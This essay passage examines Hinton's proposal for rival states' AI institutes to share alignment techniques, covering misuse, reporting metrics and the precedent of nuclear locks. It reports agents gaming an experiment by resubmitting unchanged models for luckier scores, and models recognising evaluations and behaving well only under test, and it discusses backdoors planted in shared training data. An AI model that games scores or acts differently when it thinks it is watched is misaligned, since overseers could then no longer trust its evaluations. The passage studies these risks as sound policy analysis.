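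The case for sharing is weaker if the method works less well than it seems to. If the true chance of failure falls only to 5% but the rival believes it has fallen to 1%, the rival still deploys, and sharing reduces the danger only if q is above 50%. But the rival might eventually have found a method of its own, in which case the sharing state has given up only a temporary advantage and D is smaller.

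### Obedience, benevolence and misuse

A rival may use its deployed model to do harm, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that some alignment techniques make this easier. Nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that does not reliably do what they want. Alignment techniques make an AI's behaviour predictable and useful, and they can also replace good goals with bad ones. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

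How easily someone can misuse a technique depends on their access to the model. Any user can try a jailbreak, but retraining a model with RLHF requires permission to adjust it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. A state that develops its own AI has all of this access. It could take a method for weakening a model's tendency to seek power or deceive people and use it to strengthen that tendency instead.

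The argument has less force against an AI that is benevolent rather than obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AI aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave out nobody who could then be exploited. They also distinguish an AI whose goals match people's goals at one time from an AI whose goals change whenever people's goals do. An AI with a fixed concern for people is harder to turn against them than one that adopts whatever its owner wants next. If it were also much more capable than people and aimed to resist misuse, it would probably succeed in most cases.

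States in Hinton's network would share the technique, not the finished AI. A method that can make an AI care about everyone can probably make it care about one ruler or one nation, unless something in the method prevents this, and nobody has shown how to build in such a limit. An AI that resists misuse may also resist correction. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its goals after training, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that this would also let people redirect it towards catastrophic ends.

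This leaves Hinton with a difficult choice, because the technique that governments are most likely to share only stops an AI from seeking control and does nothing to stop governments from misusing that AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. They see no direct way for such research to cause a misuse catastrophe, because it does not give the AI new goals. However, it would also make bad goals more stable.

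### How much independence the proposal needs

Hinton says that methods for making AI benevolent and methods for making it smarter "may be moderately independent", which allows for some overlap. His proposal could still work if they overlap somewhat, because states would choose what to share. They could hand over principles, filtering rules and training examples while withholding any method that also raises performance. Even if the two were completely independent, the deployment problem would remain, because a technique that only made a model safe would still make it fit to deploy.

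Moderate independence is enough only if the techniques that states can safely share include one that works on a system smarter than people. The techniques that developers add after pretraining are the easiest to separate, but Dung and Mai doubt that the most common of these will be sufficient. RLHF relies on people to judge a model's answers, and they may be unable to do so once the model is far more capable than they are. Representation engineering does not have this weakness, but it could fail if a model learned early in training to hide its goals.

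Dung and Mai see fewer ways for Scientist AI to fail. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain and predict things but not pursue goals. Developers would have to train it from scratch in a new way, so explaining how to make it safe would largely mean explaining how to build it. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would make the method less valuable to a rival but also make the rival less likely to use it. Hinton's idea of giving an AI a moral sense before it reads about murder poses a similar difficulty. If concern for people has to develop along with intelligence, as it does in a child, a state could not explain how it produced that concern without revealing much of how it made the AI intelligent.

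## How institutes could exchange results without exposing their models

Premise 4 of Hinton's argument is that an institute can share its results without sharing the model. He described the design in only a few sentences in December 2025, but they imply a series of steps. An institute would apply a technique to one copy of its country's smartest AI, leave another copy unchanged, and test both for signs of wanting control. If the technique made a difference, institutes abroad would then try it on their own countries' models. To retrain a model, each institute would need either the model's connection strengths or a company willing to do the training.

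Hinton told Zhao that he would love to see collaboration like that on the space station, which the US and Russia kept up even when they were getting along very badly. The station's partners work on one shared object and can see whether each other's parts work, but members of Hinton's network would not be able to inspect each other's models.

### How much a report would reveal

A more detailed report makes it easier for a foreign institute to repeat the work, but it also reveals more about the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) show how much detail is needed. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, whose connection strengths anyone can download. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the training objective,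 the data and how it was made, and the settings. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper omitted anything needed to reproduce the run.

Such a paper gives away no secrets about an open model, but it could show a rival part of the training recipe for a frontier model. Chen and colleagues also ran one experiment on a secret model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. In about 60 hours, another Claude model tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Readers learn roughly what worked and very little about how Anthropic builds Claude, which is what Hinton wants. But nobody outside the company can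 repeat the experiment without access to that early version.

An institute could get around this by developing a technique on open models, publishing it in full, and then reporting only how much it helped on the secret model. Chen and colleagues used a score that would suit such a report:

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

An institute could report what share of the gap to a perfect honesty score a technique closed, without revealing the model's scores. A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap, and so does a rise from 80% to 90%, so a foreign institute that learned only the share could not work out how honest the model was to begin with. The drawback is that it also would not know how dishonest the model still was.

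The training data need not reveal much either. About three quarters of the agents' methods trained a model partly on its own outputs, which a program had sorted or labelled using a rule. A country could share the rule, and others could apply it to their own models' outputs.

### Whether to believe a rival's results

A foreign institute cannot check a claim about a model it has never seen, but it can try the technique on its own model, so a false claim may do no more than waste a trial. Sabotage is a greater worry. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could use joint research to insert a backdoor, a hidden flaw that its maker can exploit later. They discuss this mainly for shared infrastructure and for tools that check compliance with agreements, but a rival could also hide a backdoor in a training program or dataset. To protect compliance tools, they suggest developing them in the open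 and paying outsiders who find flaws. Institutes could do the same with benevolence techniques, since the proposal doesn't require those to be secret.

An honest institute can also be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research done by AI could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. They consider this a danger even if no AI is sabotaging the work, because developers would be confident in a model that was not aligned. A network of institutes would catch some of these errors by repeating each other's work, but it would miss an error in a test that every member used.

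Institutes would also have to guard against selective reporting. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a luckier score. Honest selection also inflates scores, though to a lesser degree. Chen and colleagues took the best result for each kind of misbehaviour from roughly 150 attempts, and they acknowledge that the highest of many noisy scores looks better than it is. A foreign institute that received only that score could not correct for this.

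Chen and colleagues froze each paper before anyone saw the result, so that the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning afterwards. Institutes could do the same across borders. Before a trial, an institute would send its counterparts a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code that doesn't reveal the plan but would no longer match it if anyone changed the text. When the institute later published the plan, the others could check it against the hash. Each institute would also have to report a result for every hash it sent, or it could register a hundred plans and publish only the one that worked.

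Another remedy is to let an outsider see the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read Anthropic's internal report for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, and published their assessment as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders judge confidential evidence without publishing it, but it would be harder to use between rivals. The reviewers relied solely on the company's report, and a government is unlikely to trust a favourable review if its rival could have blocked an unfavourable one.

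### Whether a technique would work on a different model

Zhou Bowen, questioning Hinton in Shanghai, doubted that one method could make models of different intelligence levels benevolent. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Their agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion connection strengths. One kind was power seeking, defined as covert or harmful action to gain an advantage the model did not need. For each kind, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five tests. The researchers then used another test that the agents had never seen, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model in all ten cases.

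They next applied a leading method for each kind of misbehaviour to a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement carried over. A foreign institute would similarly take a finished method and run it on a model the method's inventors had not used. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents had worked towards only one test. An institute would therefore have to show that a method succeeds on several different tests before others could expect it to work for them.

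The jump in size was small compared with the one Hinton's network would face. A model 4.7 times larger than these is still far smaller than GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Chen and colleagues also got good results on models with 32 and 72 billion connection strengths, but the agents searched for new methods directly on those models, so the results do not show that a technique found on a small model works on a larger one. They also did not test whether the improvements last when a developer further trains the model extensively for other tasks, as the receiving country probably would.

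Institutes could reduce the risk by trying each technique on open models of several sizes from several developers, and by reporting failures as well as successes. If a technique worked on every model up to a certain size but failed on larger ones, that would be a useful warning. Such trials already happen despite the rivalry between the US and China. Chen and colleagues used several models from Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen, and two of the researchers work with Anthropic. The team has published its code and tests.

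### Models that suspect a test

All these remedies assume that a test shows how the model would behave in ordinary use. A model that recognises the test might behave well only during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

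A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, during behavioural audits, the company looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

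A hypothetical case shows how badly this could mislead Hinton's institutes. Suppose a model seeks control in 20% of situations it believes are real, but in only 2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, the institute will measure a rate of

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%.

Suppose the model had behaved the same way in tests and in real use until the institute applied its technique, and that the technique only taught it to recognise tests. The measured rate would fall from 20% to 2.7%, and the institute would report a success to every other country, even though the rate in real use would still be 20%.

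The institute could separately analyze the trials in which the model did not suspect a test. Only 40 of 1,000 trials would qualify, with about eight attempts to seek control among them, and these trials might be unusual in other ways. The institute could instead use representation engineering to weaken the internal pattern that goes with suspecting a test, and see whether the model then behaves worse. The goal is for the model to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested in their experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, and Hinton's network could adopt the same rule.

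These checks require access to the model's internal activity. The national institute would have that access, but its counterparts abroad would not, so they would again have to trust its results. Sharing the tests could also make them less useful, because a future model might learn to recognise them from published descriptions.

### What rivals can share more easily

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperation between geopolitical rivals. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give a rival a chance to do harm. They then examine four areas of research.

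| Area | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used | Inspectors might see a data centre's security systems |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | States might shape the rules to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A rival might use it to develop harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing models together | Some testing methods also improve a model's performance |

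Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas, verification and protocols, to be easier for rivals. In verification, one side confirms a claim the other has already made, so the two can agree beforehand on what inspectors will learn. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty fixed. Protocols mostly consist of what all parties already know.

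Infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for many purposes. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, and a rival can use the same techniques. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks. A joint test may also require privileged access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that these two areas are harder, but not that rivals should avoid them.

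Training methods for alignment are not among the four areas, so the study does not directly test Hinton's case. Its closest discussion is one sentence in the historical section, where Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stops an AI from copying and improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing it reduces global risk and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information.

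The study is still useful to Hinton's network because verification could help the institutes trust each other's results. Bucknall and colleagues recommend joint work on verifiable audits, which let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate. An institute could then prove that it tested the model it named and got the score it reported. This would not prove that the model was benevolent, since a model that hid its aims during the test would produce a genuine but misleading score.

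### The precedent of nuclear locks

Rivals have shared a safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the US shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, who take the case from Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, say this was possible because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

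Neither condition clearly holds for AI. Everyone in the 1960s knew what a nuclear explosion was, but governments today disagree about whether an AI could take over. Some techniques for making AI benevolent, such as a rule for filtering documents, are simple enough to explain, but one that shaped all of a model's training would not be. The lock was also easier to trust, because Soviet engineers could build their own version and check that it stayed shut without the right code, whereas an AI might behave differently when it is being tested.

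RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same precedent. It argues that the US may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest, and that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. But it suggests that the US might do better to avoid technical matters and work with China on risk management protocols or incident reporting. Hinton's proposal is less cautious and closer to what happened in the 1960s, when the US gave the Soviet Union a design.

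### The institutes that already exist

Several governments already run a network like the one Hinton proposed. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego at which the UK became coordinator, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

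The network's members work together on testing. In their November 2024 pilot, they compared the settings each had used and ran the tests on two software platforms, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The next exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A third exercise dealt with AI agents, and AISI does not list the US among the participants.

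The network's first guidance document, completed in 2026, is also about evaluation. It includes advice on getting the best performance out of a model, which Bucknall and colleagues consider especially sensitive to share with a rival. The members can share this advice more comfortably because most of them are allies or close partners. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. Hinton's institutes could follow the same rule.

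None of these joint exercises involved sharing methods for training models to be benevolent, though some members work on the subject separately. The UK institute invests in research through a programme called the Alignment Project, and developers use the institute's test results to strengthen their models' safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In May 2026, the UK institute also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, as AISI announced. The UK institute's access differs from what Hinton described, because it has tested models from American companies such as Anthropic as well as working with institutes abroad.

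China is not a member. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 as a coalition of existing Chinese research institutions. Its main role then was to represent China in international discussions, and unlike the UK institute, it was not responsible for testing frontier models. To take part in Hinton's plan, China would need to give the association, or some other body, access to its best models.

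The existing network focuses on testing, which could contribute more to Hinton's aim than it appears to. Chen and colleagues' agents found their methods by trying to do well on good tests, and did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in computing fees. If that holds for larger models, a country with a reliable test for power seeking could find a technique suited to its own model without any rival having to reveal one. But developers would need a test that a frontier model could not recognise as a test, and Chen and colleagues expect the worst failures to be harder to measure, because some may appear only over days of work or may not have a test yet.
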